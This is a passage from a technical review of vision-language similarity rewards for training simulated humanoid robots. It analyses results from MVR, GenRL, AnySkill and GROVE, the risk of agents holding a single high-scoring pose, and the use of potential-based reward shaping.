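| Sit_Simple | 822 ± 101 | 294 ± 65 | 554 ± 245 | 861 ± 19 | 750 |
| Sit_Hard | 512 ± 155 | 323 ± 46 | 559 ± 192 | 757 ± 109 | 750 |
| Balance_Simple | 257 ± 54 | 654 ± 335 | 216 ± 18 | 300 ± 58 | 800 |
| Balance_Hard | 92 ± 11 | 107 ± 25 | 97 ± 18 | 96 ± 11 | 800 |
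| *Movement* | | | | | |
| Walk | 511 ± 299 | 535 ± 355 | 737 ± 195 | 927 ± 2 | 700 |
| Run | 648 ± 187 | 15 ± 1 | 501 ± 180 | 749 ± 57 | 700 |
| Stair | 283 ± 121 | 45 ± 4 | 211 ± 56 | 209 ± 166 | 700 |
| Slide | 515 ± 106 | 163 ± 41 | 494 ± 22 | 735 ± 143 | 700 |

In Run, the robot has to reach 5 meters per second. In Walk, Stair and Slide, it has to move at about 1 meter per second on flat ground, stairs or slopes. In Sit_Hard, the chair starts in a random place and can move when the robot pushes it. In the balance tasks, the robot stands on a tilting board.

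MVR passed the threshold on six of the nine tasks, and VLM-RM passed it on none. Adding the image score hurt performance most on three of the four movement tasks. On Run, the return fell from 648 to 15, with almost no difference between seeds, so one unlucky run can't explain the drop.

But the held-pose argument doesn't fully explain the pattern. The image score did no harm on Walk, a movement task, but it did a lot of harm on both sitting tasks, where the robot should hold a pose. So something other than the difference between poses and movements must also have lowered VLM-RM's returns.

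The way the researchers ran this baseline may be part of the reason. To save computing time, they trained a network to predict CLIP's score from the simulator state, using pictures from one episode in nine, and rewarded the agent with the predictions, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues had scored a picture at every step. An agent can exploit errors in the trained network as well as errors in CLIP. The researchers also used ViT-H-14 instead of the larger ViT-bigG-14.

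MVR's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. An appendix table comparing it with the original RoboCLIP code lists lower MVR returns for the same tasks: 581 on Run, 622 on Slide and 705 on Sit_Hard. All three are below the success thresholds, and the Run return is also below that of the task reward alone. Luo and colleagues don't explain the difference. With three seeds per task, different batches of runs could plausibly vary this much.

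On Run, the task that best illustrates the case for video scores, MVR did best with the smallest weight on the score, 0.01. At that weight the score hardly counts, because the added term can change the reward by at most 0.02 per step, or 20 points over 1,000 steps, while the task reward can contribute up to 1,000.

MVR's effect also depended on the learning algorithm. With SAC, an older algorithm, MVR made little difference to the return on Run (280 with it, 299 without) and lowered the return on Sit_Hard from 264 to 172, though it helped on Stand and Slide.

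On the ten Meta-World tasks, the average success rates were 54% for MVR, 51% for RoboCLIP, 47% for VLM-RM and 44% for the task reward alone. These gaps are small given only five seeds. The researchers write that MVR did worse than the task reward alone on four of the 19 tasks, but their main tables show this for only two, Stair and a task in which the agent pushes a block backward.

### Did anyone see the robot hold a pose?

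Luo and colleagues argue that optimizing image–text similarity for running leads the robot to repeat the pose that best matches "running", but they don't report seeing this happen. They make the claim in their introduction and in the caption of a diagram, and they don't describe the posture of any agent trained with VLM-RM. A return of 15 on Run could come from a robot frozen in mid-stride or from one that falls over at once.

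Their VLM-RM agents also received the task reward, as did the RoboCLIP agents. The researchers explain that locomotion is hard to learn without it. The held-pose argument assumes that nothing else rewards movement, which is false here. With the made-up scores above and the largest weight, 0.5, holding the best frame for 1,000 steps would earn only 20 more points from the scorer than running would. Competent running earns hundreds of points in task reward. So even if the VLM-RM agent on Run did end in a held pose, that pose was probably not its best option. It is more likely that training got stuck there, because the robot gets little task reward for trying to run before it can, and an easy 20 points may be enough to keep it in the pose.

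A second experiment removed the task reward from MVR rather than VLM-RM, so the agents got only the added term. Their returns collapsed to 7.7 on Stand, 1.5 on Run, 0.8 on Slide and 2.6 on Sit_Hard. Luo and colleagues conclude that the visual signal can complement a task reward but not replace it.

The result on Stand is odd, though, because other humanoids had learned to stand from an image score alone. The sign of the reward may explain it. The added term is always negative, so without a task reward the agent is penalized at every step. If a fall ends the episode, as it does in many humanoid environments, the agent can reduce its total penalty by falling as fast as possible. That would produce returns close to zero on every task. The researchers report no episode lengths that would confirm this, but a quick fall fits the return on Stand much better than a held upright pose does.

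The study's most direct test of images against videos is a variant called MVR-CLIP, which replaces the video–text score with CLIP's image–text score and keeps the rest of the method. Luo and colleagues report that performance fell, and conclude that videos are critical. The result supports their view, but the variant also uses a different pretrained model, so the number of frames isn't the only difference.

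### One camera or four

For four tasks, the researchers trained MVR with each camera alone and compared the results with their usual random choice among the four:

| Task | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit_Hard | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

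The camera made no difference on Stand. On Sit_Hard, the two side views were much better than the other two, which Luo and colleagues suggest is because the distance between robot and chair is easier to judge from the side. On Run, the 180° camera alone beat the random mixture by 126 points, with a standard deviation of 6 across seeds.

The researchers write that going from one view, the 90° camera, to four adds 98 points on Run, 96 on Slide and 98 on Sit_Hard. Compared with the best single camera for each task, the four-view mixture scores 77 points higher on Slide and 33 higher on Sit_Hard, but 126 lower on Run. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to know the best camera in advance.

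In another variant, the researchers rendered all four videos of an episode and gave them to ViCLIP together. This took four times as much computation and did worse than the random choice on all four tasks, scoring 673 on Run and 511 on Sit_Hard. They think joining the videos disrupts the continuity of fast motion.

The clearest result for hidden limbs comes from a tenth HumanoidBench task, in which the robot walks through a dense forest of thin poles. MVR reached 956 on this task, compared with 602 for the task reward alone. The researchers report no single-camera result for it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using several cameras and how much from visual guidance in general.

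These experiments measured how well agents did the task when the guidance came from different directions. None of them tested whether agents exploit a camera.

### Bad sitting postures without CLIP

The study describes some wrong postures, but CLIP didn't cause them. The researchers took 20 episodes from an agent trained on Sit_Hard with the task reward alone. In some states, the robot sat on the chair's leg, leaned against the chair or perched on its edge. The task reward was high in these states because the robot was close to the chair.

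A trained MVR reward, applied to the same states, gave the bad postures lower values. The two rewards matched on clear successes and clear failures and differed mainly on the states in between. So a hand-written reward can produce false positives too, and a video score can correct some of them. However, the agent in this comparison never trained on the MVR reward. An agent that did might find other postures that the MVR reward overrates.

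### Standing, walking and running under an image score alone

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for the held-pose argument. It trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run, using either an image–text score or a video–text score as the only reward. The image scorer was SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and the video scorer was InternVideo2, which processes eight frames at a time.

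Their agents learned from a fixed set of recorded movements instead of trying things out. The recordings included plenty of walking and running, so an agent that failed to run didn't fail because nobody had shown it running. The researchers used ten seeds and rescaled the true task reward so that 0 is a random agent and 1 an expert. The table shows the results for one of their learning methods, which uses a learned model of the environment:

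| Task | Image score | Video score |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| Quadruped, stand | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Stickman, stand | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Walker, walk | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped, walk | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Stickman, walk | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Walker, run | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Quadruped, run | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Stickman, run | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.00 | 0.56 |

With the image score, the agents averaged 0.90 on the three standing tasks and 0.20 on the seven moving ones. With the video score, they averaged 0.74 and 0.67. The learning method and the recordings were the same. The scorers differed in more than the number of frames, and Mazzaglia and colleagues had tuned the task sentences for the video model. But the agents did better on standing with the image model, whereas a generally weaker model would presumably have made them do worse there too.

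A comparison of two learning methods also suggests that the highest-scoring behavior for "walking" isn't walking. TD3 searches freely for the highest score, while IQL stays close to the behavior in the recordings, so TD3 should do worse when the highest-scoring behavior isn't the intended one. With the image score, TD3 did better than IQL at making the walker stand (0.93 to 0.67), but worse at making it walk (0.14 to 0.41) and run (0.09 to 0.24). With the video score, TD3 reached 0.88 on the same walking task and IQL reached 0.40, so a general weakness of TD3 doesn't explain its low walking result with the image score. The pattern is less clear for the other bodies. The quadruped did about equally badly with both methods, and TD3 failed to make the stickman stand at all.

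Mazzaglia and colleagues don't describe what the failed agents did, so their study doesn't document a held pose either. All ten TD3 agents on the walker's walking task ended with nearly identical low scores, which suggests they settled into similar behavior. They may have stood still, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

Using video can cause the opposite problem. The method proposed in *GenRL* turns the task description into a short sequence of target states and rewards the agent for matching it. It performed worse than simpler methods on some static tasks, which *GenRL* attributes to targets that are often slightly in motion even when the task is to keep still.

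### The one clear case came from a video scorer

In the TADPoLe study, Luo, He and colleagues trained a simulated dog to walk, using ViCLIP's score for the latest eight frames as the reward. They report that the dog learned to strike one pose and hold it indefinitely. Its average true return was 15, compared with 280 for a dog trained on the real walking reward. This matches the behavior expected from the arithmetic, but ViCLIP scores videos, so it isn't a case of frame-level CLIP.

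The dog example shows that a video scorer doesn't guarantee movement. If ViCLIP's score for "a dog walking" depends mostly on the dog's appearance, a video of a motionless dog in a good pose can outscore one of a dog walking clumsily. The reward then adds up as it does with single frames, except that each score covers an eight-frame clip.

A humanoid given the same kind of reward did take steps, but sideways and in a lopsided posture. Its average return was 26, with a standard deviation of 40 over five seeds.

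The researchers also tried LIV, a frame-level scorer based on CLIP and tuned on videos of robots. With LIV, the humanoid's return for walking was 0.65 and the dog's was 17, and they say that the agents learned nothing meaningful. These results may not support the held-pose argument, because LIV also did badly at standing, a static task. The humanoid's return there was 11, far below VLM-RM's. The researchers didn't test VLM-RM on walking.

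The researchers' own video method, which uses a text-to-video model, scored 146 for the humanoid and 60 for the dog. The humanoid's score was the highest of any agent trained without access to speed or joint data, but it was only about half of what the real reward produced. The researchers also warn, without giving an example, that the image version of their method may leave an agent motionless for some sentences, because it can reward a match with the noun instead of the action.

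*RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) imitates a generated video of the task instead of maximizing a similarity score. It finds recorded states of the agent that resemble the video's frames, then looks for a policy that visits those states in the same proportions. In the four-frame example, a runner spends a quarter of its time in each frame, so a robot that holds one pose the whole time would be a poor imitation, even if that frame has the highest score. The method also compares several frames at a time to capture velocity.

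### Adding a score can change the best policy

Most practical systems add the similarity score to a task reward, as the MVR baselines did. Suppose the task reward is R, the score is C and the agent gets R + wC at each step. Over an episode, let running earn J₁ from the task and S₁ from the scorer, and let holding a pose earn J₂ and S₂. The held pose becomes the better policy when

w(S₂ − S₁) > J₁ − J₂

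In the example, S₂ − S₁ is 40. If running earns 700 more task reward than the pose, the agent should stop running only if w exceeds 17.5. With w = 0.5, it should keep running.

But a small weight can still change *how* the robot runs. Suppose one gait earns 750 from the task and 260 from the scorer, and a slower gait earns 740 and 300. With w = 0.5, the totals are 880 and 890, so training favors the slower gait. The scorer is also more likely to outweigh the task when the task reward is rare. If an agent gets 1 point for finishing and nothing before that, even a small score at every step can add up to more than 1.

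### Rewarding the change in score

*Potential-based shaping* removes this problem by rewarding changes in the score. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, such as CLIP's score for a picture of it. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

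The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the final state counts as zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so this term is the same for every policy and doesn't change which policy is best for the task.

In the same example, with γ = 1, suppose the robot starts in a standing pose that scores 0.20. If it runs, each stride brings rewards of 0.04, 0.04, −0.04 and −0.04, which cancel. If it moves into the best pose and holds it, it gets 0.10 once and then nothing. At the end of the episode, the robot loses its current score, so its total is −0.20 in both cases.

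Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this form and traced some well-known failures of added rewards to bonuses that lack it. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. MVR's added term isn't a difference in potentials, so the guarantee that the best policy stays the same doesn't cover it. Luo and colleagues claim only that their reward leaves the best policy approximately unchanged.

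### Details that can break the guarantee

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, stress that the final potential must be zero when episodes have a fixed length. Otherwise the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains and rewards the agent for its last pose. This matters little with strong discounting, since with γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps the last score counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its value. With γ = 1, it counts in full, so a running agent would benefit from moving into a high-scoring pose just before the episode ends.

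The discount in the shaping formula must also match the one in the return. A natural simplification is to reward the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). *MineDojo* (2022), a project on agents in the game Minecraft, did this with a video scorer. When the reward was the raw score at every step, an agent could learn to stare at an object without approaching it, which is another form of the held-pose problem. Rewarding the change in score between steps worked better on such tasks.

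If the return is discounted, however, plain differences don't cancel completely. Over a long episode, their discounted sum is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

The part in the second pair of brackets is the return from the raw score. Plain differences therefore rank policies in the same order as the raw score, and the held pose still earns a higher return than running, but by much less. With γ = 0.99, its advantage is about 4 points under the raw score and about 0.04 under plain differences. Almost any reward for moving would outweigh the smaller advantage.

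*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to language agents, using a language model to judge how much of a task the agent has completed. It points out that an agent receives −(1 − γ)Φ per step when its potential doesn't change, a small penalty for making no progress. For a pose that scores 0.30, that is −0.003 per step at γ = 0.99. In the standard form, this isn't a net penalty. A robot that moves from 0.20 into the pose first gains 0.097, then loses 0.297 while holding it for a long episode, and again ends with −0.20.

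Zhao and colleagues deliberately depart from the standard form by discounting future rewards more steeply than the shaping formula does, so that the potentials of intermediate states count toward the return. This may be sensible when the potential measures real progress, but with CLIP's score as the potential, it would again reward an agent for holding a high-scoring pose.

### Why the change in score can't define the task

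Potential-based shaping is safe because it adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return. If it is the only reward, running, standing and falling over therefore all earn the same return, and the agent has no task to learn.

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that each action will bring. Wiewiora (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential and training without shaping. So CLIP's score, used as the potential, would give the agent only a first guess about which states are good. Training can refine that guess if there is also a task reward, but otherwise gradually erases it.

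Müller and Kudenko tested how much a bad first guess matters on robot-arm tasks, without CLIP scores. They asked a vision-language model which of two images was closer to the goal, trained a network on its answers, and used the network as a potential alongside a true reward for success. In one experiment, they replaced the model's answers with artificial ones of known accuracy. Even when every answer was wrong, the arm learned to open a door. When they instead added the outputs of a similar network directly to the true reward, training settled on worse policies in three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

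Despite the guarantee, most successful robotics projects add bonuses directly instead of using the potential-based form, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of running in a simulated humanoid.

VLM-RM is meant to replace a true reward, so needing one is a serious obstacle. This is less of a problem for the lotus position, which is hard to define in code, because the agent is supposed to hold that pose. In a running task, a held pose is a real danger, but forward speed is easy to read from the simulator and can serve as the true reward.

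## Humanoids limited to human-like movement

Restricting the agent's movements, instead of changing its reward, can also discourage degenerate behavior. A *motion prior* is a controller trained on recordings of people, and an agent that acts through one is limited to human-like movements. This should rule out many of the contortions an unrestricted agent could find. But the agent can still hold a pose, because people also stand still. It can also perform the wrong action convincingly, because most human movements don't match any given sentence.

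*AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated humanoid with a motion prior and a frame-level CLIP reward. The humanoid learned a range of actions, but it did much better when the researchers first rewrote the instructions as single poses.

### How AnySkill works

AnySkill has two levels. The *low-level controller* moves the joints. The researchers trained it on 93 recordings of people walking, jumping, dancing, kicking, greeting and so on. An encoder turns each recording into a code z of 64 numbers, and the controller learns to reproduce the movement from its code. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell whether two successive body states came from the recording or from the controller. The controller's reward is

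r = −log(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the states came from the recording. At D = 0.5 the reward is 0.69, and at D = 0.9 it is 2.3. Since the discriminator compares successive states, it can penalize an unnatural change of posture, which CLIP can't do from one frame.

The researchers then freeze the controller and train a separate *high-level policy* for each instruction. This policy picks a new code six times a second, and the controller follows each code for five steps. The high-level policy's reward has two parts:

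r = ω_c · cos(picture, sentence) + ω_s · exp(−4‖z − ẑ‖)

The first part is the usual CLIP similarity. The second is a bonus for choosing codes close to ẑ, the code of a randomly chosen recorded movement. The controller has only learned to handle codes like those of recorded movements, and given a very different one, it might move in a way that no longer looks human. The bonus falls from 0.67 at a distance of 0.1 to 0.02 at a distance of 1. Cui and colleagues don't report the weights ω_c and ω_s, so it's unclear how tightly the bonus restricts the policy.

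The simulation always resets if the robot's head falls below 15 centimeters, and it resets with 80% probability after eight drops in CLIP similarity. The researchers describe these drops as successive, but their published algorithm counts any eight, because the counter doesn't return to zero when the similarity rises.

The difference matters for a task like running. In the four-frame stride used earlier to illustrate held poses, the score falls at two of every four steps. A runner would reach eight drops and trigger the reset rule after 16 steps, or about half a second, while a robot holding a pose would never trigger it. If the program matches the published algorithm, this rule gives agents another reason to hold still.

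### Rewriting movements as poses

Cui and colleagues name two kinds of instruction that AnySkill handles badly. "Do yoga" covers so many poses that training does not easily converge on one. The agent may not complete the circle when told to "walk in a circle", because the image-based reward gives too little guidance about direction. Cui and colleagues don't describe what the agent did instead in either case.

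They responded by having GPT-4 rewrite the instructions. Their prompt asks it to describe only one possible pose, in a single frame instead of a sequence, using fewer than eight words. "Kick" became "left leg forward, right leg retreats", and "Waltz dance" became "left foot step backward, right hand extends".

This roughly doubled the average rating for task completion, from 3.06 to 6.16 out of 10. But it avoids the held-pose problem without solving it, because a robot that stands with its left leg forward and its right leg back satisfies the new sentence without kicking anything. The researchers also don't say whether people judged the videos against the original wording or the new one. If they used the new one, part of the improvement may come from an easier task.

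### How people rated AnySkill

The researchers tested five descriptions, including "raise two arms", "dance and turn around" and "coiling the arm, throw a ball". They paid 24 online workers to rate the results from 0 to 10. They compared AnySkill with several of its variants and with AvatarCLIP and MotionCLIP, which use CLIP to produce animations without a physics simulator. The CLIP scores are apparently cosine similarities multiplied by 100.

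| Method | Completion | Naturalness | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AvatarCLIP | 4.29 | 4.74 | 21.1 |
| MotionCLIP | 3.16 | 4.93 | 21.2 |
| AnySkill | 6.16 | 6.23 | 24.2 |
| … without the early resets | 5.05 | 4.88 | 21.9 |
| … with the original wording | 3.06 | 4.48 | 20.8 |
| … with the VLM-RM reward | 3.15 | 4.36 | 19.5 |
| … with a video score | 2.37 | 4.90 | 21.4 |

AnySkill did best on all three measures, but its variants, which had the same motion prior, looked no more natural than the two animation methods. So the prior didn't guarantee natural-looking movement. This may be because the high-level policy can switch abruptly between movements that are each human-like. The raters may also have found a movement less natural when it didn't fit the description.

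The VLM-RM row adds to the doubts about goal-baseline regularization. The researchers say this reward removes agent-specific details from the text, which is the purpose of regularization. With the same controller, it cut the completion rating by about half. However, they don't report the regularization strength, and strong regularization also did harm in the original humanoid experiments.

The video row is harder to interpret. The researchers describe the video score as an average of CLIP's image vectors over several frames. In a second table, a reward called AvgPool, based on the same earlier work, scored 5.09 for completion, compared with 2.37 in the video row. The researchers don't explain the difference, so these figures are weak evidence about whether averaging over frames helps.

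The researchers also tested AnySkill on tasks with objects, such as kicking a ball and opening a door. The completion rating was 5.42, lower than for the five descriptions above, but the CLIP score was slightly higher, at 24.5. One would expect this pattern from exploitation, but the sentences and scenes also differed, and CLIP scores for different sentences aren't directly comparable.

### Stillness in MotionCLIP

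*HumanTOMATO* (2023) reports that a frame-level CLIP score can produce movements that are too smooth or even still, though in a system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. That system, MotionCLIP, trains a network to generate animations, renders them as pictures and uses CLIP to bring the pictures closer to the text. In one of *HumanTOMATO*'s examples, the first and last frames are almost identical.

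This fits the argument that a frame-level score gives an agent no incentive to move. But MotionCLIP's network doesn't collect a reward over an episode as an agent does, and another part of its training could also have smoothed out the movement.

### What GROVE adds

A year later, largely the same group tried to fix AnySkill's reward. *GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two levels of control but rewards the high-level policy with a weighted sum of a CLIP score and a number computed by a program that a language model writes for each instruction.

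They get the CLIP score from *Pose2CLIP*, a small network that predicts CLIP's image vector from the robot's joint angles. To train it, they rendered 1.7 million frames of human poses in Blender, a 3D graphics program, with realistic textures and lighting. They rendered each pose from five angles, from front to rear in steps of 45°, and averaged the five CLIP vectors. A pose that looks right only from the front should therefore score lower than one that looks right from all five angles. The views cover only half a circle, so only one side of the body is shown in profile.

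Pose2CLIP still scores each frame separately. Its input for this humanoid is three angles for each of 15 joints, without speed or height above the ground. It therefore gives the same score to a robot in mid-jump and to one on the floor with the same joint angles.

The researchers checked Pose2CLIP in two ways. On held-out poses, its predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.86 with the real ones. This number is hard to judge, because pictures of the same figure in different poses tend to have similar CLIP vectors anyway. The second check is more useful. They asked 25 people how well various poses matched various descriptions, and compared the answers with the scores from six methods:

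| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIP on the simulator's own pictures | 0.37 |
| … with a red circle around the robot | 0.38 |
| … with a different subject in the sentence | 0.38 |
| … with the VLM-RM correction | 0.36 |
| CLIP on the Blender pictures | 0.49 |
| Pose2CLIP | 0.48 |

Realistic pictures helped much more than changes to the sentence did. This supports what Rocamonde and colleagues found for kneeling, and it does so without training an agent, so differences in training can't explain it. But the numbers don't show how good any of the scorers is. The measure is

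1 − √Σ(M − H)² / √Σ(M² + H²)

where M holds a method's scores and H the human ratings, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each description. Two unrelated tables of evenly distributed random numbers would get about 0.50. The baseline for these particular ratings could be much lower, since it depends on how they are distributed, but Cui and colleagues don't report it.

### Constraints written by a language model

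For the second part of the reward, the researchers give a language model, o1-preview, a list of the robot's joints and ask it for a short program that rewards the described action. The program can use positions, rotations and speeds, so it can measure things that CLIP misses. In the prompt, the researchers also tell the model that other components already keep the robot upright and human-like.

The one example in the supplement from this model, for "boxing with two arms", shows that such a program can also favor a held pose. Its reward is

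(exp(−d₁/0.2) + exp(−d₂/0.2) + exp(−d₃/0.2)) / 3

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from each hand to the torso and d₃ is the distance between the hands. The reward is highest when both hands rest against the torso, and it includes nothing for movement. A punch that takes one hand 0.6 meters away cuts that hand's term to 0.05. A robot that keeps its guard up and never punches would therefore earn more than one that boxes. Pose2CLIP can't correct this by rewarding movement, because it also scores one pose at a time.

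The supplement includes programs from two other language models for the same instruction. Gemini 1.5 Pro's version directly rewards slow hands, for a "stable boxing stance". GPT-4o's version rewards arm speed but refers to joints numbered 16 to 21 on a body with only 15, so it wouldn't run as printed. Cui and colleagues don't show what an agent learned from any of the three programs.

During training, the researchers use the CLIP score to decide when to replace the program. If the average score over all parallel simulations falls for eight steps in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes a new program. This can catch a program that leads the robot far from anything like the description, but not one that leads to a wrong pose with a good CLIP score. The threshold is also low compared with the scores of the humanoids' finished motions in this study, which ranged from 0.23 to 0.29.

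### Ratings beside CLIP scores

The researchers tested five instructions: "running while jumping hurdle", "conduct the orchestra", "walking like a model", "position body in a shape of 'C'" and "playing the suona" (a Chinese wind instrument). Thirty people rated the videos from 0 to 10. The comparison included MoMask and MotionGPT, which generate movements after training on text–motion pairs, and TMR, which retrieves an existing recording to match the text.

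| Method | Completion | Naturalness | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Complete methods* | | | |
| AvatarCLIP | 1.62 | 4.79 | 22.1 |
| MoMask | 3.62 | 6.72 | 22.4 |
| TMR | 3.79 | 5.97 | 18.9 |
| MotionGPT | 5.21 | 6.55 | 23.1 |
| AnySkill (CLIP only) | 6.11 | 5.94 | 23.9 |
| GROVE | 7.92 | 6.79 | 29.0 |
| *Partial versions of GROVE* | | | |
| Program only, never replaced | 6.62 | 5.91 | 23.0 |
| Program only | 6.65 | 6.18 | 24.1 |
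| Pose2CLIP only | 6.79 | 5.95 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP + program | 6.95 | 6.29 | 24.1 |
| Pose2CLIP + program, never replaced | 7.27 | 6.74 | 25.3 |

AvatarCLIP had a higher CLIP score than TMR but less than half its completion rating. One likely reason is that AvatarCLIP uses CLIP to produce its motions, which inflates its score. TMR doesn't try to raise the CLIP score of a picture. *Text-Conditional Contextualized Avatars For Zero-Shot Personalization* (2023) describes how AvatarCLIP generates candidate poses with a model of human poses and then fits a motion to them.

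But that can't be the whole explanation, because MoMask also had a higher CLIP score than TMR and a slightly lower completion rating, even though it learned from pairs of texts and motions and not by raising a CLIP score. The five complete methods other than TMR rank in the same order by CLIP score and by completion rating. So the CLIP score was a fair guide to overall quality in this comparison, except that it ranked TMR too low. Because GROVE also trains on CLIP, its CLIP score of 29.0 is weak evidence that it follows instructions better, and the human ratings are better evidence.

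The ratings also have problems. The group that developed both AnySkill and GROVE chose the instructions and ran the study, though it randomized the order of the videos and repeated some to check consistency. With only five instructions, a 5-point difference on one changes a method's average by 1 point. AvatarCLIP's completion rating was 4.29 in the first study and 1.62 in this one, which shows how much the ratings depend on the instructions and raters.

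TMR's naturalness rating is also questionable. TMR retrieves recordings of real people, yet raters found its motions less natural than those of three methods that generate or simulate movement. The raters probably marked down motions that didn't match the text, in which case the rating doesn't measure only how human the movement looks.

Cui and colleagues report in their abstract that GROVE improved completion by 25.7% and naturalness by 22.2%. In their table, the improvements over AnySkill are 30% and 14%, and they don't explain how they calculated the figures in the abstract.

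### Running without clearing the hurdle

The researchers report that agents trained with ordinary CLIP alone failed the hurdle instruction, running with very little vertical movement. Agents trained with Pose2CLIP clearly jumped, and those trained with the full system also prepared for the jump and landed naturally.

Robots with this kind of controller could jump, so the motion prior can't be why the CLIP-only agent didn't. Its camera may have contributed. In AnySkill, the camera turns to keep the robot's pelvis in the center of the picture, so a jump moves the background more than it moves the robot. But agents rewarded only by the language model's program also stayed close to the ground, so this failure can occur without CLIP.

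Pose2CLIP doesn't receive the robot's height, so it can't have rewarded the jump directly. It may have rewarded a hurdler's leg position, and jumping may have been the easiest human-like way to reach that position. If so, the motion prior supplied a part of the action that Pose2CLIP couldn't measure.

The supplement adds little about odd movements. When the researchers never replaced the language model's program, the robot made only a small hop, too low to clear an obstacle. MotionGPT, which doesn't train on a CLIP reward, tended to stay upright and make small movements. According to one caption, AnySkill "consistently fails" to perform the requested actions, which is hard to reconcile with its completion rating, the highest of any rival method. Cui and colleagues don't describe the postures in those failures.

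### Bowing without a motion prior

GROVE's comparison with VLM-RM tests something else, because the humanoid learned to bow from scratch, without a motion prior. The researchers asked for a bow at a right angle:

| Reward | Textures | Completion | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RM | Original | 1.66 | 411 minutes |
| VLM-RM | Improved | 3.48 | 411 minutes |
| GROVE | Original | 6.28 | 47 minutes |

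Better textures doubled VLM-RM's rating, as the kneeling experiments would suggest. GROVE did better still with the original textures. The researchers credit the language model's program, which is plausible because a right angle is easy to compute from joint data. They don't describe the postures that VLM-RM produced. They also don't specify which CLIP model they used for it, which matters because only the largest of four models had worked for training a humanoid to kneel.

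GROVE also worked without a motion prior on four other tasks, including running for a four-legged "ant" and sideways walking for a robot dog. Raters scored task completion between 7.24 and 8.90. Each reward combined CLIP with a program, so the results don't show how well CLIP alone would have done.

### Did the CLIP-only agents exploit the scorer?

The CLIP scores suggest that AnySkill's shortfall did not come from agents exploiting CLIP. If they had exploited it, their motions should have scored higher than motions that followed the same instructions better. But GROVE's motions, which people preferred, scored 29.0 on average, and AnySkill's scored 23.9. Even the agents trained on the language model's program scored 24.1, slightly more than those trained on CLIP itself.

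This suggests that AnySkill's agents often missed motions that would have earned them more reward, which is a failure of search rather than exploitation of CLIP. A reward that changes irregularly from one pose to the next could cause this, and so could the reset rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the averages cover five instructions and an agent could still have exploited CLIP on one of them. AnySkill doesn't give separate scores for the hurdle task or specify whether the images behind the reported scores match those used for training.

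An outside test of AnySkill gave worse results. In *Re²MoGen*, Zheng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method on 40 descriptions. AnySkill's CLIP score of 20.0 was the lowest of the five existing methods tested. A vision-language model also graded each video for accuracy and naturalness. AnySkill scored 0.95, above only MotionCLIP at 0.75, while their method scored 2.72. They attribute AnySkill's results to the instability of reinforcement learning and a reward that evaluates moments instead of whole movements.

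Zheng and colleagues' descriptions included sequences such as "bend down and jump up", which AnySkill's rewriting step is meant to avoid. They removed the subject of each sentence but don't mention rewriting the sentences as poses, so their test may have left out the step that helped AnySkill most. AnySkill's low CLIP score is also hard to diagnose because they measured it with ViT-L/14, whereas the original AnySkill trained on the smaller ViT-B/32. An agent could exploit the model it trained on and still score badly on the other. Their own method has the same conflict as GROVE, since it searches for poses with a high CLIP score and then reports CLIP scores as a result.

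### Motion priors with other rewards

More recent work without CLIP rewards helps separate the effect of a motion prior from that of the scorer. In *Humanoid Badminton* (2026), a robot trained without a prior returned the shuttlecock reasonably often, but it moved abruptly and didn't learn all the strokes. The reward measured real success, so the missing prior mainly affected how the robot moved.

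A prior that encourages human-like movement doesn't ensure that the movement suits the task. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to play tennis. A single policy didn't learn both forehand and backhand strokes from the task reward alone, or with a prior that only encouraged human-like movement in general. It learned both when the prior also took the task into account and guided the robot toward movements suited to each moment.

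The strongest recent results for text instructions come from methods that learn the link between words and movement from motion data. In *Progressively Learning Heterogeneous Skills in a Unified Latent Space*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that their simulated humanoid succeeded in 96.9% of text-to-motion tests, or 81.7% when it started from a neutral pose. Like AnySkill, it acts through a frozen controller trained on human movement. But the researchers still had to add a training step to stop it from relying on shortcuts instead of the meaning of the text.

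## Positions that look right from only one camera

A motion prior limits how a robot moves but doesn't make up for what the camera misses. A picture shows each object's direction from the camera but very little about its distance. An agent can therefore earn a high score by lining things up from the camera's viewpoint, as tourists do when they pose "holding up" the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

### Sideways errors and depth errors

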